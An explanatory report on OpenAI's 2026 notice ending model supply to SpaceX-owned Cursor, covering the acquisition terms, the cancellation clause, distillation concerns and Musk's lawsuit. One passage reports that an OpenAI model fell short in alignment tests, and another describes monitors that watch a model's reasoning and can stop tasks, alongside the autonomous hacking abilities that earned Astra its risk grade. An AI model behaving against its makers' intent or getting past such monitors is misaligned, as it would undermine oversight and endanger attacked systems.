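# OpenAI's break with Cursor and Musk's charge that Altman and Brockman stole the nonprofit

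## What happened in August 2026, and who is involved?

On Friday 28 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told SpaceX that it intends to stop supplying its AI models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought two weeks earlier, and proposed 12 November 2026 as the shutoff date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and helped found OpenAI, replied early on Saturday 29 August on X, the social network that SpaceX owns. According to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), a Reuters report, he wrote that he "couldn't care less" and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, were untrustworthy and had stolen a nonprofit.

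OpenAI's statement was about a supply contract and whether Cursor's new owner would honour it. In the remarks the press quoted, Musk disputed none of this and returned to the subject of a charity founded in 2015. But both disputes involve the same few people, and OpenAI's case for leaving Cursor depends on which companies Musk owns.

### OpenAI and its founders

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, an organisation that has no shareholders, must use its assets for a stated purpose and may not pay out profits to the people who run it. Altman, Brockman and Musk were among the founders, and Musk helped to finance it. He left the board in 2018. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm that capped what investors could earn. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, which can make money for its shareholders but whose directors must also weigh a stated public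 purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a stake in the corporation.

Musk says these changes betrayed what the founders had promised. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cancels Cursor Partnership Citing Distrust of Elon Musk* reports that he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, lost in May 2026 when a federal jury found that he had filed too late, and has said he will appeal. His post of 29 August repeated an accusation from that lawsuit.

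### SpaceX, xAI and X

SpaceX, best known for rockets and the Starlink satellite network, got its AI business by acquiring Musk's company xAI. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for about $44 billion and renamed it X, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X at $33B valuation* (2025). In March 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the Grok models. xAI acquired X effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026, according to *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public in June. Some press reports, and Cursor itself, use the name SpaceXAI for the AI business inside SpaceX.

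The prospectus treats both mergers as deals between entities "under common control", an accounting term meaning that the same party, in this case Musk, controls the buyer and the seller. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and the company expected him to hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the share sale.

So OpenAI has good grounds for speaking of "Elon Musk's companies" as a group, at least as far as control goes. But SpaceX had no part in the contract that OpenAI says Twitter broke after Musk took over. The newspaper article OpenAI links to for this complaint dates from April 2023, nearly three years before Twitter's successor became part of SpaceX. OpenAI's inference from Twitter's conduct to SpaceX's is only as sound as the assumption that Musk decides how each company treats its contracts.

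### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models that do part of the programmer's work. Its maker, Anysphere, started in 2022, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B*. OpenAI says it has worked with Cursor for nearly four years, almost the whole life of the product. In announcing its sale to SpaceX, Cursor describes a path from completing a programmer's next few lines of code to "AI teammates" that take on whole pieces of work. Software of the latter kind is usually called a coding agent. It is a model that reads files, edits them and runs tests without waiting for a person to order each step.

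Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and its chief executive, was 25 when SpaceX agreed to buy the company (The National, 2026). Reuters now describes him as a SpaceX executive as well. He and Musk both responded publicly to OpenAI's notice within a day. Musk professed not to care about OpenAI as a supplier, while Truell, who still hoped to keep it, wrote on X that Cursor was speaking with the OpenAI team to resolve the issue.

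SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in April 2026 that gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion in SpaceX shares, and the purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing that Verdict cites.

### How a coding tool rents its models

A company can sell AI help with programming without owning a large model. When a programmer chooses an OpenAI model from Cursor's menu and asks for a bug fix, Cursor gathers material the model will need, such as recently opened files, the conversation so far, and code that looks relevant. It sends this material and the request from the programmer's computer to its own servers, which pass them to OpenAI through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules that lets one program call on another. The model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. Its answer returns through Cursor's servers,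 and Cursor shows it to the programmer as text or as proposed changes to the files.

An agent can repeat this loop dozens of times for a single task. The model's first answer may be just a call to open another file or run the tests. Cursor does this and sends the result back to the model, which produces the next step.

OpenAI keeps the model, and Cursor receives answers one call at a time, which it pays for under a model supply contract. OpenAI can therefore end the arrangement by no longer answering Cursor's calls, and it has nothing to recover. The arrangement also makes Cursor less dependent on OpenAI than it may look, because Cursor can send much the same requests to another company's model, though programmers may well notice a difference in the results.

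Cursor has long spread its requests around in this way. In *Cursor*, a short note from May 2025 on the tool's security documentation, Willison (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and xAI as the outside models that Cursor used, depending on the user's preference. Musk's xAI was thus supplying Cursor more than a year before Musk's SpaceX became its owner. In July 2026 Cursor added three versions of GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest family of models. *GPT-5.6 now available in Cursor*, an announcement on Cursor's forum, described them as strong at long engineering tasks.

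A second way to reach an outside model is own-key access. The programmer opens a paid account with OpenAI and enters that account's key, in effect a long password, in Cursor's settings. OpenAI then bills the programmer directly and Cursor's contract is not involved, though the requests still pass through Cursor's servers. According to an OpenAI help page, such a key works only for the chat and agent features that run on the programmer's own machine. Autocomplete and the agents that run on remote servers use models that Cursor supplies or selects.

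Cursor also has its own models, which no outside supplier can withdraw. Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 run on Cursor's infrastructure, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*.

### Why a new owner matters to a supplier

Whoever runs the servers in the middle can keep copies of a model's answers and use them to train another model, a practice called distillation. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities, usually for much less than it cost to develop them. The Week's *‘Violated previous contract’* (2026) uses the term for Musk's admission that xAI had used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. OpenAI said in its statement that this violated its terms of service.

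When Cursor was independent, OpenAI's risk came from a young company that depended on its suppliers' goodwill. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, makes Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. OpenAI cites breaches by X and xAI, and it fears what SpaceX might do with Cursor. It does not allege that Cursor itself has ever misused its models, and it writes of "enormous respect" for the Cursor team.

A change-of-control clause gives one party to a contract certain rights, in this case a right to cancel, when the other party gets a new owner. Suppliers want this protection because a sale can replace the customer they chose with a stranger or an opponent. OpenAI says that its agreement with Cursor contains such a right and that the right lasts for a limited time. The sale alone was enough for OpenAI to cancel, so it did not have to show that Cursor had broken the contract.

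### Supplier and competitor

OpenAI supplied models to Cursor, but it also sells a competing coding agent, Codex. When SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, Fortune (2026) described the aim as getting a coding agent that could compete with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A programmer who uses an OpenAI model through Cursor brings OpenAI some revenue, but subscribes to Cursor and uses Cursor's product every day. If that programmer switches to Codex, OpenAI gains both the subscription and the daily use. Codex can also run inside Cursor as an extension that does not depend on Cursor's contract with OpenAI.

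SpaceX and Cursor had been training a model together for months before the notice went out. Cursor presented Grok 4.6, released in the week of the sale, as an early result of that work. By late August, OpenAI was supplying a company that both competed with Codex and was helping to build a competitor to GPT.

That gives OpenAI a commercial motive alongside the one it stated. The market research firm IDC makes this connection in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), writing that the decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument". But a commercial motive doesn't prove that the stated one was a pretext, and rivalry doesn't always drive a supplier away. Anthropic also sells a coding agent and supplies models to Cursor, yet hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing power for its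 Claude models in Cursor. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic has a partnership with SpaceX and so has its own reasons to stay on good terms.

### Chronology

- 2015: Altman, Brockman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2019: OpenAI creates its capped-profit company.
- 2022: Musk buys Twitter, later renamed X.
- 2024: Musk sues OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.
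- 2 February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI, and X with it.
- May 2026: A jury finds that Musk brought his suit too late.
- 14 August 2026: SpaceX's purchase of Cursor takes effect.
- 28 August 2026: OpenAI gives notice that it will end the supply contract; Musk replies the next morning.
- 12 November 2026: The shutoff date that OpenAI proposed, ninety days after the purchase. OpenAI's help page described it as still awaiting confirmation by both companies and added that Cursor could end access sooner.

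## Why did SpaceX buy Cursor, and on what terms?

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which gave OpenAI its right to cancel, began as an option. On 19 April 2026 Anysphere granted SpaceX an exclusive right to buy it, and the two companies signed a separate agreement on computing power the same day, according to Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, which draws on the later merger agreement. Two days later SpaceX announced on X that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*, the New York Times reported just after the post that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $50 billion, then changed its story to match SpaceX's account.

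### How the option worked

SpaceX's call option gave it the right, but not the obligation, to buy Cursor at an agreed price until the end of 2026. Meanwhile, SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing power, and the two companies would improve existing models, including Grok, and perhaps build new ones. SpaceX could see how the joint work went before deciding whether to buy.

SpaceX would owe $10 billion if it gave up the option, or if Cursor pulled out over a serious breach by SpaceX. SpaceX's prospectus divided this into $1.5 billion for ending the option agreement and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services under the compute agreement, though press reports often called the whole amount a break-up fee.

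So once SpaceX had signed, it could expect to spend at least about $10 billion. Since buying Cursor would cost another $50 billion, a purchase made sense if SpaceX thought the company was worth more than $50 billion, not $60 billion. The form of payment also favored buying, because SpaceX would use its own shares for the purchase but would have to pay the fees in cash after its stock market listing. The $10 billion in fees was more than an eighth of the $75 billion it planned to raise.

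Cursor could not sell to a higher bidder while the option ran. It also scrapped a funding round, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, still judged Cursor the clear winner. Its owners would get either about double the company's valuation of five months earlier or $10 billion in what Granda called "free funding". That description leaves out the risk that OpenAI and Anthropic would stop supplying Cursor, since they knew from April on that a competitor might soon own it. If they had done so and SpaceX had then decided not to buy, Cursor would have lost those suppliers despite receiving the $10 billion.

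### From option to purchase

Granda expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if their joint training produced a coding model that could rival Codex and Claude Code. In May, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that SpaceX would go ahead 30 days after its shares began trading. But SpaceX announced the purchase on 16 June, within days of the listing and before the public could test the first joint Grok model. It may have seen internal results that outsiders had not.

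SpaceX then told the US securities regulator that it expected to complete the deal in the third quarter if the authorities approved. The deal closed on schedule on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

The option fixed the price at $60 billion, payable in SpaceX shares. Under the prospectus, SpaceX would divide that sum by its average share price over the seven trading days before closing, so a higher share price would leave Cursor's owners with a smaller stake in SpaceX. In mid-June this looked like a bargain for SpaceX. Its shares had listed at $135 and were trading above $200, and Fortune (2026) wrote that investors' appetite for them had transformed the economics of the deal for Musk. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* put the cost at about 2 per cent of SpaceX's market value, down from 5 per cent when the companies announced the option.

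Most of that advantage had gone by August. SpaceX shares stood at $136.20 on the day the deal closed, barely above the listing price. Cursor's shareholders received about 389 million shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. At $200 a share, 300 million would have been enough. The shares issued were roughly 3 per cent of the company, close to the 3.5 per cent dilution that Fortune (2026) had warned shareholders about before the listing. The count also implies a price of about $154 a share, so either the average included days when the price was higher than at closing or the final agreement used a different formula. At the closing day's price, the shares were worth about $53 billion.

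### What $60 billion bought

Cursor's valuation rose from about $2.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $29.3 billion that November, according to Blockport's *SpaceX gets option to buy AI coding firm Cursor for $60B*. By April 2026, Cursor was reportedly in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. By Granda's figures, it then had more than a million daily users and a revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of $2 billion. SpaceX had agreed to a price of $60 billion, or 30 times that run rate.

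June estimates of Cursor's annual revenue differ widely. Before the listing, Fortune calculated that SpaceX would pay 20 to 30 times Cursor's run rate, which implies revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion a year. ABI Research gives a reported figure of $4 billion, which would lower the multiple to 15. Cursor may have grown that quickly, but none of these numbers comes from published accounts.

Revenue also makes a company like Cursor look stronger than it is, because part of each subscription goes to the makers of the models it uses. Cursor has not disclosed its profits. According to the prospectus, it had $2.7 billion in cash and about $550 million in liabilities at the end of its financial year (Garfinkle, 2026, *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises*).

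### What SpaceX wanted

SpaceX had enormous data centres and a model that few businesses used for programming. Musk had acknowledged that Grok "is currently behind in coding", according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts*. Cursor had a popular product, corporate customers and engineers who knew how to train a coding model. The merger agreement refers to contracts that some of Cursor's staff shareholders signed before the deal. Buyers commonly use contracts of this kind to make part of an employee's payout depend on staying.

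Semafor points out that owning Cursor lets SpaceX keep both the subscription fee and the payment for the model when a subscriber picks Grok or Composer instead of an OpenAI model.

SpaceX also wanted Cursor's record of how programmers work. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes prompts, cycles of revision and decisions about software architecture as valuable data, and says it expects access to them to improve the training of its models, including Grok. Code is well suited to training because a computer can check much of it by running the program and its tests. Whether the programmer keeps or rewrites a suggestion is another clue to how well the model did.

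This part of the business case is relevant to the risk of distillation because a full record of Cursor sessions would include answers from OpenAI's models. SpaceX did not list outside models' answers among the data it wanted, and wanting usage data is not evidence that it planned to misuse it. But weeks before the sale closed, OpenAI could read in a public filing that SpaceX meant to use Cursor's data to train a competing model.

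Granda was unconvinced by the purchase and took it as an admission that xAI was far behind. He argued that if xAI's own models were competitive, SpaceX would not need to pay an outside team to train coding models on its machines. The Next Web saw arguments for and against the purchase. Companies had begun to use software that sends each job to the cheapest adequate model, and some claimed savings of 97 per cent. If competition comes down to the cost of each task, owning the chips helps, but $60 billion is harder to justify for the product that runs on them.

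### What Cursor wanted

Cursor gave its own reason in April, writing that it had wanted to push its model training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". The partnership gave it the use of Colossus, xAI's group of data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX puts their capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s, Nvidia's best AI chip until 2024.

Cursor's $2.7 billion in cash would have lasted little more than two months at the rate Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX, which was $1.25 billion a month for the use of about 325,000 chips. Cursor did not need a cluster of that size. Business Insider reported that it would get tens of thousands of chips for one model, Composer 2.5. But Truell said in June that the next model would use ten to twenty times more computing power than Cursor could previously obtain, according to Zeff (2026) in *Can Cursor Remain a Platform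 for OpenAI and Anthropic’s Models Inside SpaceX?*, a WIRED article.

Cursor needed strong models of its own because its suppliers had become its competitors. Zeff writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling programmers $200 monthly plans that could provide well over $1,000 worth of model use. A company that has to buy its models from them would struggle to match that offer. Sacra reports that the rise of Claude Code led Cursor to declare a state of emergency and prioritize training its own model.

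Joining SpaceX eased that problem but did not make Cursor independent. Cursor had previously bought models from several companies, and now it belonged to a company that made its own. It also had to share Colossus, because SpaceX had rented out large parts of the system's capacity to Anthropic and Google for a combined $2.15 billion a month. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in June that it was unclear how much would be left for Cursor. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it also had enough capacity for its own models. Either side can end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

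### Composer and Grok 4.5

Cursor released Composer, its first model built to work as a coding agent, in late 2025. Composer 1.5 used more than twenty times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it did. For Composer 2, Cursor added continued pretraining, which trains an existing model on a large body of additional material before reinforcement learning begins. Cursor says Composer 2 reached "frontier-level performance at a fraction of the cost of other models". Composer 2.5 followed, and in June xAI began offering it in Grok Build, its own programming assistant.

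The joint work led to Grok 4.5 in July 2026. SpaceX had said in June that the jointly trained model would appear in both Cursor and Grok Build (Nusca, 2026, *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*). The Next Web describes Grok 4.5 as a model for coding, legal and financial work, in the same class as Anthropic's large Opus models and priced below its rivals. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August.

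The announcements show that the partnership could produce models quickly and sell them cheaply, which was half of what Cursor wanted. They give less evidence of how good the models are. Cursor published no test scores with its April claim about Composer 2 or its August note on Grok 4.6, and The Next Web's comparison of Grok 4.5 with Opus doesn't include a score either. It is therefore unclear whether a programmer who lost access to OpenAI's models would find Grok an equal replacement.

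SpaceX now had two overlapping products, Cursor and Grok Build, and SiliconANGLE said in June that it might discontinue some of the overlap. By early December, Cursor had taken the name Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

### Would the outside suppliers stay?

Two days after the April announcement, Granda wrote that Cursor's strongest protection against competitors was the freedom to use whichever model worked best. He presumed that SpaceX's ownership would end that freedom and push users towards Grok, which risked driving away the people who made the product valuable.

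People close to Cursor told Zeff that it wanted to keep offering models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others after the sale. Cursor declined to comment officially, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX did not respond. Eno Reyes, chief technology officer of Factory, a smaller competitor, thought it "super unclear" whether SpaceX's rivals would cut Cursor off.

There were reasons to expect OpenAI to stay with Cursor. Cursor was one of its largest customers, and OpenAI executives had once held preliminary talks about buying the company. The OpenAI Startup Fund had also invested in Cursor's first two funding rounds, so it stood to receive SpaceX shares from the sale. The fund tied OpenAI to Cursor less closely than its name suggests, because its money comes from outside investors such as Microsoft, and OpenAI says it is not an investor in the fund.

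None of this was a promise. When the deal closed, Cursor told customers to expect more capable models at lower cost and did not mention its outside suppliers. SpaceX had therefore bought a product that appealed to customers partly because of models that other companies could withdraw. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would withdraw its models, but Constantin reported on 3 December that the two companies had agreed to a new deal that keeps them in the product.

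## What did OpenAI decide, and how does the cutoff work?

OpenAI's notice of 28 August began a 76-day transition in which Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but get no new ones. The contract is not public, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from OpenAI's four-paragraph statement.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI addressed the notice to SpaceX, although its contract was with Cursor. Its blog post described an intention to "wind down our contract" and a "proposed shutoff date". The notice itself may well have been firmer, because a company that wants to use a right to cancel usually has to state plainly that it is cancelling.

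OpenAI said that 12 November gave the maximum notice the contract provided for and was the latest date to which it could delay the cancellation. It could apparently have chosen an earlier date, so the choice helped developers. It also helped OpenAI, because one of its largest customers would keep paying for almost eleven more weeks.

The refusal to provide future models had no such delay. Cursor could keep offering the GPT-5.6 family it had added in July, which *GPT-5.6 now available in Cursor* introduced as Sol (the flagship), Terra (for everyday work) and Luna (the cheapest and fastest). It would not get later models, starting with Astra, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. AI companies now replace their best models every few months, so Cursor's OpenAI models would probably have looked dated well before November.

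OpenAI also promised to "go above and beyond" for developers, but its statement named no specific measures. Its help page explains how to keep using its models in Cursor. Besides using their own key or the Codex extension, programmers can use a gateway, a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure that provides access to models from several makers. The programmer or their employer opens an account with the gateway and enters its address and credentials in Cursor's settings. Gateways have the same limits as a programmer's own key, and they may not pass on some of a model's settings.

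This help is slightly at odds with OpenAI's reason for leaving, because own-key requests still pass through Cursor's servers, where SpaceX could in principle collect some of OpenAI's answers for training. Each programmer or employer would now have a direct contract with OpenAI, which could close one account without cutting off everybody else. Far fewer answers would probably pass through Cursor, too. But the cutoff would only have reduced the exposure that worried OpenAI. The Codex extension suits OpenAI better, because it runs separately from Cursor's own agent and brings the programmer into OpenAI's product.

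### The cancellation clause

OpenAI's limited time to cancel presumably began on 14 August, because control normally passes when a sale closes and the buyer receives the shares. The proposed shutoff date falls on day 90, counted from that date.

The most likely explanation for the 76 days is that OpenAI had 90 days from the sale to end the agreement and chose the last of them, since 90 days is a common period in contracts and 76 is not. That would also explain the phrase "maximum notice", which is otherwise odd because contracts more often set a minimum. If the cancellation had to take effect by day 90, notice given on day 14 could run for 76 days at most. This evidence is only circumstantial. The contract might instead set a short deadline for giving notice, perhaps 15 or 30 days, and a separate limit on how long the transition may last.

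How much choice OpenAI had in August depends on which of these is right. If only the end date mattered, OpenAI could have watched SpaceX for another month or two and then cancelled at shorter notice, which would have hurt developers. If it faced an early deadline for notice, it had to decide almost at once. Either way, its right to cancel would have run out before SpaceX had owned Cursor long enough for OpenAI to learn much. A company can train a model on a supplier's answers using its own machines, and the supplier may not find out for years.

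Waiting therefore carried a risk that giving notice did not. If OpenAI let the deadline pass and SpaceX then misused the models, OpenAI would have needed another ground for leaving, most likely a breach it could prove, or would have had to wait for the contract to expire. If OpenAI gave notice and SpaceX turned out to be trustworthy, OpenAI would have lost some goodwill and perhaps some revenue, but the companies could still sign a new agreement. Even a supplier that thought misuse fairly unlikely might prefer to give notice.

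This is a good argument for OpenAI's timing, but it would hold for almost any supplier whose customer had just been bought by a competitor, so it doesn't support the charge that Musk's companies break contracts. OpenAI may also have had a middle course, which was to ask SpaceX to extend the deadline while they worked out audits or rules for handling the models' answers. It is unclear whether OpenAI asked for this before 28 August.

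Without seeing the contract, outsiders also can't tell how long the agreement would otherwise have run, whether OpenAI needed a reason to cancel, or whether ending it early meant either side owed money. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was entitled to withhold new models during the transition. Doing so would have breached the agreement if Cursor had a right to each new model on release, but not if the contract covered only models the two companies had agreed on.

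### Why OpenAI brought up Astra

OpenAI mentioned Astra in only one sentence of the statement, writing that advancing capabilities give the company "a new level of accountability" for ensuring that people use the model within its terms. The model's name links to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a 7 August post about Astra's ability to break into computer systems.

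OpenAI grades its models by how much harm they could do, under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity. The grade above is "Critical", and a model can reach it by either of two routes:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and builds working attacks on them, with no human involved.
- It devises a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carries it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

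After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical grade for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI had thus still not settled the grade when it wrote to SpaceX three weeks later. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this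 test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer once a hardened browser opened an HTML file.

OpenAI did not explain what this had to do with Cursor, but the safeguards it described for Astra suggest an answer. OpenAI refuses more kinds of requests from accounts it considers risky, and its monitoring of high-risk users now covers more context. These measures work best when OpenAI knows who is making a request. When requests arrive through Cursor, OpenAI's customer is Cursor, and OpenAI may need Cursor's help to tell one programmer from another or to follow up on a suspicious one. OpenAI wrote that with large partners it relies on custom contracts so that the integration "provides for safety at scale", which presumably includes this kind of help. Distillation would add to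 the danger, since a model trained on Astra's answers might acquire some of its hacking skill without its refusals.

Much of Astra's protection does not depend on the customer, however. OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden cyber requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to persuade the models to comply, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI runs these checks itself and planned to apply them to requests made through the API, which Cursor uses, so they would have covered Cursor's users whoever owned the company.

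Cursor's users were also unlikely to get the most dangerous version of Astra, because OpenAI planned to limit the advanced cyber functions at first to "a handful of partners" (Fortune, 2026) who would test them. Like Cursor, a gateway stands between OpenAI and the user, yet OpenAI recommends gateways on its help page.

Astra therefore explains why OpenAI might withhold its newest model from Cursor while leaving GPT-5.6 there for another 76 days. It is a less convincing reason to end the whole contract, since OpenAI could perhaps have kept supplying only the older models. OpenAI relied on its distrust of SpaceX to justify ending the contract.

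OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

### Notice and talks

When the press reported the notice, Cursor users could still choose GPT-5.6, and the two companies had not yet confirmed an end date. Some headlines nevertheless treated the partnership as already over, including Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*, although the article itself correctly calls 12 November a proposed cutoff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* did put the departure in the right month.

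At this stage, Truell replied on X that Cursor was speaking with the OpenAI team to resolve the issue. Business Today (2026) also reported that the company was in talks. OpenAI did not mention talks in its statement, but agreeing on an end date would have required some. "Resolve" could have meant a new contract or just an orderly exit, and Truell had reason to sound hopeful while customers were deciding whether to stay.

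SpaceX could offer inspections or limits on how it used answers from OpenAI's models. In return, OpenAI could offer to drop the cancellation and lift the freeze on new models. The approaching cutoff put pressure on both sides, because Cursor stood to lose a supplier and OpenAI a large customer.

### What happened on 12 November

No known news report states that OpenAI's models disappeared from Cursor on 12 November, or that the companies had confirmed that date. The best evidence, Cursor's own documentation, suggests that the service continued.

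On the day itself, Cursor's *Available models* still recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, alongside Claude Opus, for complex tasks. It also recommended keeping GPT-5.5 available to Cursor Router, a feature that chooses a model for each request, and warned that blocking that model would reduce quality. The page listed neither GPT-6 nor Astra. Their absence fits OpenAI's decision to withhold new models, although the page covers only some of the models Cursor offers.

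Cursor's *Models & Pricing* still listed OpenAI first among its suppliers on 23 November. Four days later, Cursor still offered GPT models on individual plans costing $30 a month or more. Subscribers paid each model's list price with prepaid credit from their subscription. This can't have been own-key access, because OpenAI bills programmers directly when they use their own keys.

The prices also suggest that Cursor was probably still selling GPT-5.6 Sol on 27 November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the model at $4 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, $0.40 for input that OpenAI has already stored, and $20 for output. Cursor's price table showed the same combination that day, and none of the Claude models Cursor had listed four days earlier matched it.

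A supplier's name may stay on a documentation page after the supplier has gone. Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), an outside copy of Cursor's announcements, can't settle the matter because its newest entry dates from 6 November. Cursor also says that a "trusted partner" may host some models, so its GPT requests could have gone through a cloud company by then.

The new deal that Constantin reported on 3 December makes a shutoff even less likely. The simplest explanation is that the proposed date passed and the models stayed available. OpenAI and SpaceX may have extended the old contract while they talked, or settled the main terms before the news came out. If the contract did require any cancellation to take effect within 90 days of the sale, OpenAI could not have used that clause after 12 November, so it would have had good reason to secure an extension or settle the main terms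 by then.

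## Do the past breaches OpenAI cites justify its decision?

OpenAI gave two examples of Musk's companies breaking their agreements with it, one involving Twitter and one involving xAI. The xAI example is much stronger, because Musk acknowledged the conduct under oath and it is what OpenAI feared SpaceX would do through Cursor. The Twitter example concerns a different kind of contract, and the newspaper article OpenAI links to doesn't report a breach. The xAI example gave OpenAI good reason to want more than SpaceX's word. It is more doubtful that OpenAI had to leave altogether, because on 2 December it announced a new agreement with the same owner.

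### Twitter's data contract

OpenAI wrote that after Musk acquired Twitter, the company "broke the terms of our contract (alongside many others)". It linked to a New York Times article of 27 April 2023, which the Las Vegas Sun reprinted. According to the article, OpenAI was paying Twitter about $2 million a year for a feed of every tweet, which it used to help build ChatGPT. Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022, learned of the arrangement that December, thought OpenAI was paying too little and cut off its access. The Times attributed this account to two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

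Whether Musk broke the contract depends on details the article doesn't give, such as the contract's length and how much notice Twitter had to give. If Twitter could cancel at any time, stopping the feed was a hard commercial decision, similar to OpenAI's own in August 2026. If Twitter had sold the feed for a fixed period, it was probably in breach. As a party to the contract, OpenAI should know which applied, but it also had an interest in making Twitter's conduct look bad. The article includes comments from an OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, but they concern OpenAI's profits and governance, not the data.

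OpenAI did not name any of the "many others", but Google may be one of them. In June 2023 The Statesman, citing the technology newsletter Platformer, wrote that Twitter had reportedly refused to pay its Google Cloud bills under a contract that predated Musk's takeover. The report came out during the dispute, so it can't show how the companies settled it. A habit of not paying bills would support OpenAI's view that Musk's companies treat signed contracts as open to renegotiation.

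Even a clear breach by Twitter would do little to justify OpenAI's break with Cursor, because Twitter was OpenAI's supplier, not its customer. At worst, Musk stopped delivering data he thought he had sold too cheaply, which is a good reason not to depend on one of his companies for data. But in 2026 OpenAI feared that SpaceX, as a customer, would use the models in ways it had agreed not to.

Musk may also have cut OpenAI off to keep the tweets from a rival. By the time the Times article appeared, he had registered a company called X.AI, Twitter had hired two researchers from Google's DeepMind, and he had suggested that Twitter would train a chatbot on its own data. The two unnamed people mentioned only the price, so this motive is an inference, like the one critics draw about OpenAI and Codex.

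### What Musk said under oath

Musk testified on 30 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. An OpenAI lawyer asked him whether xAI had ever "distilled" technology from OpenAI. According to TechRound, which quotes the New York Times, he answered, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." He also said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. Reuters reports that he later called it "standard practice" to use other AI systems "to validate your AI".

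Musk's admission is the word "Partly." In his first remark, he avoided the question by talking about the industry. His last remark was about validating a model, which usually means checking it, for instance by having a stronger model mark its answers. A developer can do that without training on the stronger model's output, but if the marks are then used to adjust the weaker model, it is learning from the stronger one. With that remark, Musk softened what he had said about training but didn't take it back.

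OpenAI wrote that Musk had admitted a violation of its terms, but in the reported testimony he admitted only that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok. It is easy to conclude that this broke the terms, since they bar customers from using its models' outputs to train competing models, according to Particle.news' *Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models to Train Grok in Court*, and Grok plainly competes with ChatGPT. xAI might have a defence if it had never accepted those terms, for example because it trained only on ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online.

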